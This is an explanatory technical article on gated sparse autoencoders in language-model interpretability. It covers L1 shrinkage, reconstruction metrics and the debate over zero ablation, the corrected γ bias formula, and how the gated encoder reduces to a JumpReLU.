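# Gated sparse autoencoders: separating which latents fire from how strongly

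## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and how is it judged?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to rebuild another network's internal values from a few active units, which people can examine one by one. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain a network's outputs by the computation inside it. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) introduced the gated SAE, a variant whose encoder decides which units are active separately from how strongly they fire.

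### Neurons and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each place in its computation, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector and written x. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention sublayers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayers transform each token's vector on its own. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Researchers call a specific place in a given layer a site, and they usually train a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each site.

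Each entry of an MLP's activation vector is the output of one neuron, but interpreting the vector neuron by neuron often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages web browsers send to servers) and Korean text.

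The superposition hypothesis may explain why neurons look polysemantic. Under this hypothesis, a model represents each feature of its input as a direction in the space of activation vectors. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few features are present on any one input, they interfere with each other only a little, so a layer can represent many more features than it has neurons. Each neuron would then contribute to many directions and look polysemantic. The hypothesis is unproven, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if part of a model's computation did not fit the hypothesis.

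### The baseline autoencoder

If features are directions, then x is roughly a weighted sum of a few of them, and the task is to find both the directions and the weights from a large collection of activation vectors. This is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning. Even when the directions are known, finding the weights is hard because there are more unknown weights than numbers in x. The problem is solvable only because nearly all the weights are required to be zero. Classical methods search for the weights step by step, while an SAE computes them in one pass through a small network. Bricken and colleagues preferred this approach partly because it scales to billions of examples, and partly because they worried that classical methods might be strong enough to find features that the language model itself cannot access.

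The SAE has two halves. The encoder turns x into a list of M activations, one for each latent (a learned unit of the SAE):

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

The decoder turns those activations back into an estimate of x:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder subtracts b_dec, a centre point for the data, and the decoder adds it back. The encoder compares the centred vector with each row of W_enc, which is a direction, and the matching entry of b_enc shifts the level at which that latent switches on. ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a latent is either off or positive. Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one latent, and the reconstruction is b_dec plus the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation. The M columns form the dictionary, and M, the width, is normally much larger than n. For an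 MLP layer with 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072.

One latent from their 4,096-wide SAE, for example, fires on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active and 98% of those on which its activation exceeds 5. The neuron whose activations most closely match the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

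Training adjusts the matrices and biases by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each parameter a little in the direction that lowers a loss. The loss has two terms:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖₂² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty. The L1 norm is the sum of the activations, since none of them is negative. A larger coefficient λ gives the penalty more weight, which makes the SAE sparser but its reconstruction worse.

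Researchers want to keep the number of active latents low. Averaged over inputs, this number is called L0. Gradient descent cannot minimise it directly because the count changes only when a latent crosses zero. Raising an active latent from 2.0 to 2.1, for example, leaves the count the same. The slope is therefore zero everywhere except at that crossing, where it is undefined. The L1 penalty is used as a substitute because it has a usable slope for every active latent and drives weak ones to zero. But it grows with the size of the activations as well as their number, so it also makes active latents too weak, a bias known as shrinkage.

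The penalty can also be reduced without making the activations any sparser. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder column halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and repeating this would push the penalty towards zero. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues hold every decoder column at length one during training, and the gated paper does the same.

Two papers developed this design in 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They used the same kind of loss but tied the weights, so that the encoder matrix was the transpose of the decoder matrix. A month later, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a study of the MLP of a one-layer transformer. They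 left the weights untied because they had noticed that latents with similar decoder directions learn encoder directions that tilt away from each other, which reduces interference between them. Both groups found latents easier to interpret than neurons. In the Anthropic study, a blinded rater (one of the authors) scored interpretability out of 14, and the median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for samples of a latent's activity. Cunningham and colleagues instead scored machine-written explanations, and found that the latents' advantage over other decompositions faded towards the model's last layer. The DeepMind team used the untied version with the L1 penalty as the baseline for its own SAE.

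### Dead latents

Some latents, called dead latents, stop firing during training. Once a latent's value before the ReLU is negative on every input, its output is always zero and no gradient reaches its weights, so gradient descent stops adjusting them. A wide SAE can lose most of its latents this way. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their experiments died.

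The standard remedy in the early work was resampling, which gives dead latents a fresh start on inputs that the SAE handles badly. In the procedure of Bricken and colleagues, it happens at four fixed points in training:

1. Find every latent that has not fired in the last 12,500 training steps.
2. Measure the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs, and for each dead latent draw one of them, with a probability proportional to the square of that loss.
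3. Scale the drawn input to length one and make it the latent's new decoder direction.
4. Point the latent's encoder row the same way, at a fifth of the average length of the live rows, and set its bias to zero, so that at first it fires weakly and only on similar inputs.
5. Reset the optimiser's stored statistics for the weights that have changed.

This resampling worked better than leaving the dead latents alone or restarting them at random, but it caused spikes in the loss, and training diverged when the team resampled too often. The DeepMind team used much the same procedure and reduced the disruption by cutting the learning rate to a tenth after each round, then raising it again over 1,000 steps. Resampling still changed both L0 and reconstruction quality, which made training settings harder to compare, and the team saw little pattern in which runs ended with many dead latents.

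### Sparsity against fidelity

L0 measures only half of what an SAE is for. The other half is fidelity, and squared error alone is a poor guide to it, since a small error in x may fall on exactly the part that the language model needs. Researchers therefore splice the SAE into the language model: they replace the activation vectors at one site with their reconstructions, let the model finish its computation, and record how much worse it predicts text. Prediction quality here is cross-entropy loss (CE), the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Loss recovered puts the result on a scale:

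loss recovered = 1 − [CE(reconstruction) − CE(original)] / [CE(zero) − CE(original)]

CE(zero) is the loss under zero ablation, which replaces every activation vector at the site with the zero vector. A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

Google's Gemma-7B model has a loss of 2.5426 when left alone and 19.5891 when the residual stream at layer 20 is set to zero, according to Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the gated paper. If splicing in an SAE at that layer raised the loss by 0.1, loss recovered would be 1 − 0.1/17.0465, or 99.4%.

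Loss recovered and L0 need to be read together, because an SAE can always improve its fidelity by using more active latents. One result in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a loss recovered of 0.972 at an L0 of 1,861, while *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, found an L0 of 50 to 150 a reasonable compromise across most of its measures. To compare two designs fairly, researchers train several SAEs of each with different values of λ and plot loss recovered against L0. An SAE is on its design's Pareto frontier if no other SAE of that design does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. One design is a Pareto improvement over another if its frontier is higher at every level of sparsity compared.

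Width also matters when judging an SAE. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent by having one latent for every possible vector, but it would explain nothing.

### Is zero a fair reference point?

The DeepMind team announced the gated design on the AI Alignment Forum in April 2024. In the comments, Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, objected to using zero ablation as a baseline. In his experiments it completely destroyed the model's predictions, so almost anything looks good by comparison. He guessed that GPT-2, a much weaker model, would recover about 90% of GPT-4's loss on this scale.

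The Gemma figures support his point. A loss of 19.6 is worse than guessing uniformly from Gemma's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens, which would give a loss of about 12.5. An SAE that raised the loss at that site by 1.0 would do severe damage but still score 94%. The scale also varies by site. Zeroing the MLP output at layer 20 raises Gemma's loss by only 0.1455, so the same increase of 0.1 that scored 99.4% on the residual stream scores 31% there.

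Gao and colleagues published a clearer example two months later. Their SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2% on GPT-4 when measured against zero ablation, yet GPT-4 with that SAE spliced in predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Bricken and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2023 that the ablated MLP might be an especially bad baseline and that their percentages, such as 79% for the 4,096-wide SAE, were probably overestimates.

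Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, called the zero-ablation reference point "pretty sketchy" and said he preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the average activation vector for zero. Arthur Conmy said that the team had kept zero ablation mainly for continuity with Anthropic's work. The team argued that the choice makes no difference when comparing gated and baseline SAEs, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues later explained why. At a given site, CE(original) and CE(zero) do not depend on the SAE, so loss recovered is a straight-line function of the spliced model's loss. Replacing zero ablation with mean ablation, or using the plain increase in loss, therefore changes only the numbers on the plot's vertical axis.

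That answer is right for the gated paper's question, provided that ablating the site raises the model's loss at all. Two SAEs that tie on loss recovered at one site also tie on the underlying loss, so a claim that one of them needs half as many active latents holds whatever the reference point. The answer does not justify using the percentages to measure how much of a model an SAE explains or to make comparisons between sites.

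Gao suggested expressing the damage as lost training compute, as his team's paper then did. Conmy thought this was a useful supplement but would take a lot of compute, because it requires knowing how smaller language models perform. Gao replied that smaller models take little compute to train compared with the large one, and often exist already.

A good frontier also doesn't show that the latents mean anything. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats reconstruction, recovery of a known underlying structure and preservation of the model's behaviour as separate results, none of which guarantees the others. Newer tests are meant to measure usefulness more directly, for instance by checking whether single latents pick out known concepts, but the tests themselves need to be validated. *Are Sparse Autoencoder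 Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits six SAEBench evaluations on artificial activations built from about 16,000 known features, so that their results can be compared with the right answer.

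## Why does the L1 penalty make active latents too weak?

The smallest example is an SAE with one latent. Suppose its decoder direction is already right and the input measures exactly 1 along that direction. An encoder output of f = 1 would reconstruct the input perfectly, but the baseline loss for this input is

(1 − f)² + λf

Its slope with respect to f is −2(1 − f) + λ, which is zero at

f = 1 − λ/2

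Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with λ = 1, where an output of 1/2 minimizes the loss. An output of 1 has no error and a penalty of 1, for a total loss of 1. An output of 1/2 has an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.5, for a total of 0.75. The latent is active in both cases, so the smaller output reduces the loss without increasing sparsity.

Any positive λ pushes f below 1. The squared error is lowest at f = 1, where its slope is zero, so reducing f slightly adds almost no error, while the penalty falls at a constant rate of λ. Training therefore lowers f until the error rises as fast as the penalty falls. The best value of f doesn't depend on how often the latent fires, because if it is active on a fraction p of the inputs, p multiplies both terms.

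### Soft thresholding and the Lasso

For a target strength g instead of 1, the best output is

f = max(0, g − λ/2)

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. It sets every value below λ/2 to zero, which is how the L1 penalty produces sparsity, and subtracts λ/2 from every value above. With λ = 1, a target of 0.4 becomes 0, a target of 1 becomes 0.5 and a target of 10 becomes 9.5, so weak activations lose a much larger share of their strength than strong ones. If the penalty were instead a flat λ for each active latent, the best choice would be to output exactly g when g² is greater than λ, and zero otherwise. This is hard thresholding, and it doesn't change the values it keeps.

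A ReLU encoder can perform soft thresholding exactly. If the encoder row equals the decoder direction and the bias is −λ/2, the latent's output is ReLU(g − λ/2).

If the latents' decoder directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the squared error splits into a separate term for each latent, and the penalty lowers each active latent by λ/2. The directions in a wide dictionary overlap, so the reduction varies. If two active latents have decoder directions with cosine similarity c, the penalty lowers each by λ/(2(1 + c)), which is λ/3 for c = 0.5 and λ for c = −0.5.

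This method comes from the Lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator") in statistics. In *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, Tibshirani (1996) proposed fitting a linear regression under a limit on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is equivalent to adding an L1 penalty. In an SAE, the decoder directions take the place of the predictor variables and the activations take the place of the coefficients. Tibshirani showed that for perpendicular predictors, the Lasso reduces each coefficient's absolute value by a constant, stopping at zero. Ridge regression, an older method, instead multiplies each coefficient by a constant, which shrinks them all but sets none to zero.

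Tibshirani wanted the Lasso to shrink coefficients because ordinary least-squares estimates often vary a lot from sample to sample, and accepting a little bias can make predictions more accurate. In his example on prostate cancer data, the Lasso kept the same three of eight predictors as a search for the best subset. It made their coefficients smaller than in the full regression, while the subset search tended to make them larger. Researchers add the L1 penalty to an SAE to select which latents fire, but it also shrinks the activations of those latents.

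One statistical remedy for shrinkage is to let the Lasso choose the variables and then refit their coefficients without the penalty. Gao and colleagues used this method to test SAEs for it. They recorded which latents a trained encoder switched on for each input, froze the decoder, and searched for the non-negative activations of those latents that minimized squared error. The activations rose on average in ReLU SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty and keep only the k largest pre-activations (the values before the nonlinear function) on each input.

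Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a small artificial model that represents 32 known features in 8 dimensions. In an L1 SAE with an L0 of 4.23, refitting raised the active latents by 22.5% on average and removed 91.2% of the squared error. In a TopK SAE with an L0 of 4 and no L1 penalty, refitting changed the activations by only −0.05% on average. It still removed 64.8% of the error, so shrinkage can't fully explain the 91.2% reduction in the L1 SAE. The upward shift in the activations is better evidence of shrinkage because it appeared only in the SAE with the penalty.

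### The penalty also bends the directions

So far the directions have been fixed, but training adjusts them too, and the penalty influences where they end up.

When a latent is active, the gradient of the L1 penalty with respect to its encoder row is λ(x − b_dec), so at each training step the penalty pushes the row away from the inputs on which the latent fires. Those inputs usually contain other features, so the penalty can change the row's direction as well as shorten it. The reconstruction error counteracts this, and the row settles where the two effects balance.

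The L1 penalty has no direct gradient on the decoder, but it is lower for some sets of decoder directions than for others. Suppose two features lie along perpendicular directions, and an input contains the first at strength 1 and the second at strength 2. Two latents aligned with the features can reconstruct this input exactly, with activations that add up to 3. If we replace the first latent with one that points along the diagonal between the two features, the input is √2 times the diagonal plus 1 times the second feature, and the activations add up to only 2.41. Both reconstructions are exact and use two latents, but the L1 penalty is lower for the dictionary that blends the features.

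*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves more generally that when a set of perpendicular decoder directions already spans a subspace, adding another direction within that subspace can lower the L1-penalised loss. Shrinkage leaves part of each input unreconstructed, and the extra direction can reconstruct some of what is missing, although it does not let the SAE represent anything new.

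Older theory on dictionary learning also links the L1 penalty to errors in the directions. According to *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019), which covers dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions, the L1 norm can penalise large coefficients so heavily that the true dictionary is no longer even a local minimum of the loss. *Sparse and spurious* (2014) suggests that small penalties cause only small errors. Its analysis of noiseless data sets λ in proportion to r, and targets a local minimum within any small distance r of the true dictionary. Researchers training an SAE have less freedom to reduce λ, because it must be large enough to make the activations sparse.

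The penalty may also help explain dead latents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024), a collection of informal research notes, suggests that in very wide SAEs the penalty suppresses many latents before they find a useful direction.

Unbiased activations would not guarantee a correct dictionary either. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that even after a design change reduces shrinkage, the true directions can remain ambiguous because inputs are correlated and a wide dictionary allows many alternative solutions.

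### Repairing a finished autoencoder

Wright and Sharkey drew attention to shrinkage in language-model SAEs in a February 2024 post on the AI Alignment Forum. They called it "feature suppression" and explained it with the one-latent argument above. Their loss divided the squared error by d, the number of entries in the activation vector, so the predicted reduction was λd/2 instead of λ/2. With their settings (d = 512 and λ = 0.002), the reduction is about 0.51, so a feature weaker than 0.51 would disappear from the reconstruction.

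They trained an SAE of width 2,048 on the residual stream at each of the six layers of Pythia-70M. In the first five layers, the reconstructions were on average only 84% to 89% as long as the inputs. In the last layer the figure was 99.5%.

To correct the weak activations, they added an adjustable scaling factor for each latent between the encoder and the decoder, then trained parts of the finished SAE for another 100 million tokens to minimize only reconstruction error. They measured the effect on squared error and on the perplexity gap, the increase in the language model's perplexity (the exponential of its cross-entropy loss) when the SAE is spliced in. The figures below are averages over the six layers.

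| What they trained further | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|
| The original SAE, penalty included | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scaling factors only | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scaling factors and decoder bias | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scaling factors and whole decoder | 8.8% | 24.1% |

None of these repairs changed which latents fired, so the improvement did not reduce sparsity. The scaling factors alone account for about two thirds of the best repair's improvement. But even the best repair left three quarters of the perplexity gap, so most of the damage either had some other cause or could not be fixed by this method.

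The one-latent theory predicts that weak latents need the largest upward rescaling and that the frequency of firing is irrelevant. A further test in layer 5 supported only the first prediction. The learned rescaling fell as activation strength rose, with a correlation of −0.71 on a logarithmic scale, but it also rose with frequency, with a slightly stronger correlation of 0.79. Wright and Sharkey could not fully explain this, but they identified regression dilution as another possible source of weak activations. Interference from other features adds noise to the encoder's input, and noise in an input lowers the coefficient that a regression learns for it. This bias arises in the encoder and does not depend on the penalty, so adjusting the decoder cannot remove it.

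Wright and Sharkey left the encoder unchanged in their repair because fine-tuning any of its parameters without a penalty drastically increased the number of active latents. They therefore had to keep the encoder directions that L1 training had produced, along with its choice of active latents on every input. The decoder could adapt only to those choices, and its directions hardly changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.983 between old and new directions in layer 5. This constraint is Rajamanoharan and colleagues' main objection to repairing an SAE after training. In their own experiment, correcting only the magnitudes of a baseline SAE closed just a small part of the gap between it and a gated SAE.

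The method was still attractive because it was simple. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (May 2024) reports using it, again with a fixed encoder, partly to repair the damage from removing latents after training.

Other researchers changed the penalty so that it would shrink strong activations less. One early attempt, listed in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), was by Riggs and Brinkmann, who penalised the square roots of the activations. This improved reconstructions of Pythia-70M's activations, largely by restoring their length, but did worse than the L1 penalty below an L0 of about 15. Anthropic tried a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off and so has almost no slope for a strongly active latent. The tanh SAEs had better loss recovered at a given L0, often by a wide margin,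 but their latents were much harder to interpret. Many more latents fired very often, some on over 10% of inputs. Anthropic could not correct this and set the idea aside.

### Measuring shrinkage with γ

Wright and Sharkey measured shrinkage by comparing the lengths of the reconstructions and the inputs. But a reconstruction can be shorter than its input without any latent being too weak. Suppose an input contains two perpendicular features, each at strength 1, and the SAE has learned only the first, which it outputs at full strength. The output's squared length is 1 and the input's is 2, but scaling up the output would increase the error.

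Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead measure shrinkage by the rescaling that would help most. Let s be a single factor that multiplies all of an SAE's reconstructions, and let E stand for the average over inputs. The mean squared error after rescaling is

E‖s x̂ − x‖² = s² E‖x̂‖² − 2s E[x̂·x] + E‖x‖²

where x̂·x is the dot product of the reconstruction and the input. Setting the slope with respect to s to zero gives s = E[x̂·x] / E‖x̂‖². The relative reconstruction bias γ is the reciprocal of this factor:

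γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂·x]

If γ is 1, no overall rescaling would improve the reconstructions. If γ is below 1, the reconstructions are too small, and dividing them by γ is the best overall rescaling. In the one-latent example, x = 1 and x̂ = 1/2, so γ = (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, and doubling the output restores the input. In the example with the missing feature, E‖x̂‖² and E[x̂·x] are both 1, so γ = 1.

The same algebra shows why unbiased reconstructions are generally shorter than their inputs. When γ = 1, E[x̂·x] equals E‖x̂‖², and expanding the squared error gives

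E‖x̂‖² = E‖x‖² − E‖x − x̂‖²

By Pythagoras' theorem applied to averages, the mean squared length of an unbiased SAE's outputs equals that of its inputs minus the mean squared error. If the error is 20% of the inputs' mean squared length, the outputs have the other 80%, which makes them roughly 89% as long as the inputs. Some of the shortfall that Wright and Sharkey found may therefore be ordinary error, and the length ratios of 92% to 98% that remained in the first five layers after their best repair are not necessarily a sign of remaining shrinkage. Rohin Shah, one of the DeepMind researchers, said that avoiding this confusion was the key motivation for γ, and that he expected even gated SAEs to have a ratio below 1 if lengths were compared directly.

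Because γ is a single number for the whole SAE, it can be close to 1 even when weak latents have large relative errors. Suppose two latents fire equally often but never together, with true strengths of 10 and 1. With λ = 1, their outputs are 9.5 and 0.5, so γ is 90.5/95.5, or about 0.95, even though the weaker latent has lost half its strength.

### The error in the first formula

The first version of the gated paper gave a different formula:

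γ = √( E‖x̂‖² / (E‖x‖² − E‖x̂ − x‖²) )

In the comments on the announcement by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks tried this formula on a one-dimensional case with x = 1 and x̂ = 1/2. It gave 1/√3, or about 0.58, instead of 1/2.

The exchange that followed uncovered two mistakes. The paper had defined γ as the factor that best rescales the inputs to match the reconstructions, on the assumption that its reciprocal best rescales the reconstructions to match the inputs. Marks showed that this assumption is false using two almost perpendicular vectors. The best factor for rescaling either one to match the other is close to zero, so the two factors cannot be reciprocals. Rajamanoharan found the other mistake in his derivation, where he had used the error that remains after the best rescaling instead of the SAE's actual error. The team corrected the definition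 and the formula and redrew the plot of its results.

Correcting the formula did not change the conclusion. The denominator in the old formula equals 2E[x̂·x] − E‖x̂‖², so the old value equals √(γ/(2 − γ)), where γ is the correct value. A true γ of 0.5 came out as 0.58, 0.8 as 0.82 and 0.9 as 0.905. The old value always rises with γ and equals 1 exactly when γ = 1. The first plot therefore correctly showed gated SAEs as nearly unbiased and baseline SAEs as shrunken, but it slightly understated the shrinkage.

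## How does the gated encoder split detection from magnitude?

The output of a ReLU encoder determines both which latents are active and how strongly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call these jobs detection and estimation. Only detection needs a sparsity penalty, but in a ReLU encoder the penalty also affects estimation, because both jobs use the same weights and bias.

### One threshold for two jobs

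In an appendix to the gated paper, Neel Nanda illustrates the conflict with a toy case. It has one feature, present on half of the inputs, and one latent, whose encoder direction is a fixed vector of length one. The projection p is the dot product of the activation vector with that direction. When the feature is absent, p follows N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It varies because other features are present and their directions are not quite perpendicular to this one. When the feature is present, p follows N(2, 1/4), so it usually lies between 1 and 3.

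A ReLU latent with threshold t outputs p − t when p is above t, and zero otherwise. So t affects both whether the latent fires and how strongly.

| Threshold t | Fires when the feature is absent | Fires when the feature is present | Output for p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | almost 100% | 2 |
| 1 | 16% | 98% | 1 |
| 1.5 | 7% | 84% | 0.5 |

At t = 0 the strengths are right, but the latent fires on half of the inputs that don't contain the feature. Raising t removes most of these false positives but also subtracts t from every true activation. This is soft thresholding again, with t in place of λ/2.

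A longer encoder row makes the output steeper, so the latent can also output m(p − t) for some slope m. With t = 1 and m = 2, the output is correct when p is 2, but a projection of 1.5 gives 1 and a projection of 2.5 gives 3. For inputs where the feature is present, excluding the 2% that fall below the threshold, the mean squared error is 1 with a slope of 1 and 0.22 with a slope of 2. The best slope for this threshold is 1.8, which still leaves an error of 0.17.

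The error disappears if the latent switches on only when p is above 1 and then outputs p itself. Unlike the ReLU, it can have a high threshold without reducing its output.

Nanda lists several reasons for caution. Nobody had tested the toy model empirically, and it fixes the encoder direction, which a real SAE learns. It also treats the feature as continuous, while the team's intuition was that most features are essentially binary ("is this about basketball") and that their strength reflects the model's confidence that they are present. Finally, firing on inputs without the feature helps reconstruction, since the projection there isn't zero either, and the only downsides are lower sparsity and a higher L1 penalty.

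The toy case also assumes that the feature is present on half of the inputs, while real features are present on far fewer. If this one were present on 1% of them, 94% of the latent's firings at a threshold of 1 would be false, compared with 14% in the toy case. A jump can't make the two distributions easier to tell apart. But a rare feature needs a higher threshold, and a ReLU underestimates the feature's strength more as the threshold rises.

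The same conflict may explain why weak activations are often hard to interpret. For example, the Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues found was much more reliable when it fired strongly. Nanda speculates that ReLU SAEs learn a low threshold because a higher one would distort strong activations, while small false positives add little to the L1 penalty.

### Two paths, multiplied together

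The gated encoder computes the two answers separately:

π_gate(x) = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

f_gate(x) = 1[π_gate(x) > 0]

f_mag(x) = ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

f̃(x) = f_gate(x) ⊙ f_mag(x)

The first two lines are the gate path. It computes a pre-activation for each latent, then applies a step function that outputs 1 if the pre-activation is positive and 0 otherwise. The third line is the magnitude path, which has the form of an ordinary ReLU encoder. The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two paths' outputs, so a latent keeps its magnitude if its gate is 1 and outputs zero if its gate is 0. The decoder is the same as in the baseline SAE.

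The design takes its inspiration from gated linear units, a type of neural network layer. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Shazeer credits the layer to Dauphin and colleagues and writes it as

GLU(x) = σ(xW + b) ⊗ (xV + c)

Here ⊗ is again entry-by-entry multiplication, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A later variant, SwiGLU, is now standard in open language models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). The gated encoder replaces the sigmoid with a step function and applies a ReLU to the other factor.

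The step function matters because a sigmoid gate would also affect strength. A gate value of 0.5 would halve the latent's output, so a penalty that lowered the gate would shrink the activation too. In the comments on the announcement by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Rohin Shah described the gate's pre-activations as "tainted" by the L1 penalty. The encoder should therefore use as little of them as possible. It needs only one bit per latent, on or off, which the step function provides, while the magnitude path determines the activation's strength.

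Shah was replying to a commenter, jacob_drori, who had proposed dropping the step function and multiplying each ReLU activation by a learned factor. In the toy case, such a factor changes only the slope m. It can correct the average strength, but strength is still measured from the threshold at which the latent switches on.

The step function is flat on both sides of zero, so the gate path gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, and the team had to add an auxiliary loss to train it.

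### Sharing the weights

Two separate encoder matrices would make the SAE much larger. Gated linear units raise the same problem, since they give a layer of a transformer three weight matrices instead of two. Shazeer kept the total constant by cutting the number of hidden units by a third. The DeepMind team instead made the two paths share their directions:

(W_mag)_ij = exp((r_mag)_i) · (W_gate)_ij

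Each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a positive number, exp(r_mag), which the SAE learns for each latent. The two rows therefore point in the same direction but can differ in length, and each path has its own bias.

Activation vectors in the residual stream of Gemma-7B have 3,072 entries. For an SAE of width M = 131,072 on that stream, one encoder matrix has 131,072 × 3,072 weights, or about 403 million.

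| Encoder | Extra numbers compared with the baseline | Total in the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 805.4 million |
| Gated, separate matrices | 402.8 million (a matrix and a bias) | 1,208.2 million |
| Gated, shared directions | 262,144 (r_mag and a bias) | 805.7 million |

Sharing weights reduces the increase in parameters from 50% to 0.03%. It also saves computation when the SAE is in use, because the encoder computes the matrix product W_gate(x − b_dec) once for both paths, then rescales and shifts the result.

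Sharing weights between the two paths makes the separation incomplete. The L1 penalty acts on the gate path during training, so it still influences the directions that the magnitude path uses. It has no direct effect on r_mag, b_mag or the decoder. Fully separate matrices would protect the magnitude path better, but they did slightly worse in tests.

### The tied encoder is a JumpReLU

With shared directions, the two paths collapse into a single linear layer followed by an unusual activation function. The proof takes one latent at a time. Write p for the dot product of its row of W_gate with x − b_dec, and ρ for exp(r_mag). The magnitude path's pre-activation is then

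z = ρp + b_mag

The gate is open when p + b_gate > 0. Because ρ is positive, multiplying by it preserves the inequality, so the gate is open when ρp + ρb_gate > 0. Substituting ρp = z − b_mag turns this condition into

z > θ, where θ = b_mag − exp(r_mag) · b_gate

The latent's output is therefore 1[z > θ] · ReLU(z). If θ is positive, this is the JumpReLU function, which outputs zero up to θ and z above it, so θ is both the threshold and the height of the jump. If θ is zero or negative, every positive z passes the gate, so the latent is an ordinary ReLU unit.

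The proof requires ρ to be positive, which the exponential guarantees, because a negative factor would reverse the inequality. It also requires the gate and magnitude paths to share directions. With separate matrices, the two paths could respond to different directions, and no function of a single projection can reproduce that. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats only the weight-sharing version as a JumpReLU encoder. It trains the thresholds directly, without a separate gate path.

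The same algebra shows that r_mag is redundant after training. Multiplying a latent's gate row and gate bias by ρ and setting r_mag to zero leaves its output unchanged on every input. The trained encoder therefore needs only one more parameter per latent than the baseline, the threshold θ. During training, r_mag is still useful because the penalty pulls the gate path's pre-activations towards zero, and r_mag lets the magnitude path use a different scale.

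A latent with b_gate = −1, r_mag = 0 and b_mag = 0 implements the solution to the toy case. Here ρ = 1, so θ = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1.

| Projection p | Gate pre-activation | Gate | Magnitude | Gated output | ReLU, threshold 1 | The same ReLU, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

All three latents are active on the same inputs, so they are equally sparse. The gated latent returns the projection whenever it fires. The plain ReLU outputs 1 less than the projection each time. Doubling its output gives the correct value when the projection is 2 but not when it is 1.5.

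In Lasso terms, the ReLU performs soft thresholding, while the gated latent performs hard thresholding. An L1 penalty on the output would still favour smaller values, so the gated encoder also needs a new loss.

### Earlier versions of the same function

Machine learning researchers had used this function for other purposes. In *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features*, Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014) observed that hidden units in regularised autoencoders tend to learn large negative biases. They gave the same explanation the DeepMind team would give a decade later, that each unit both selects which weight vectors take part in a reconstruction and sets their coefficients. To fix this, they multiplied the projection by a selection function that is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. They usually set the threshold to 1 for every unit, which gives exactly the latent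 worked out above.

The main difference is that a gated SAE, which learns a separate threshold for each latent, keeps those thresholds after training because its purpose is to produce sparse output. Konda and colleagues wanted features for classifying small images, so they removed the threshold after training and used a plain ReLU without a bias.

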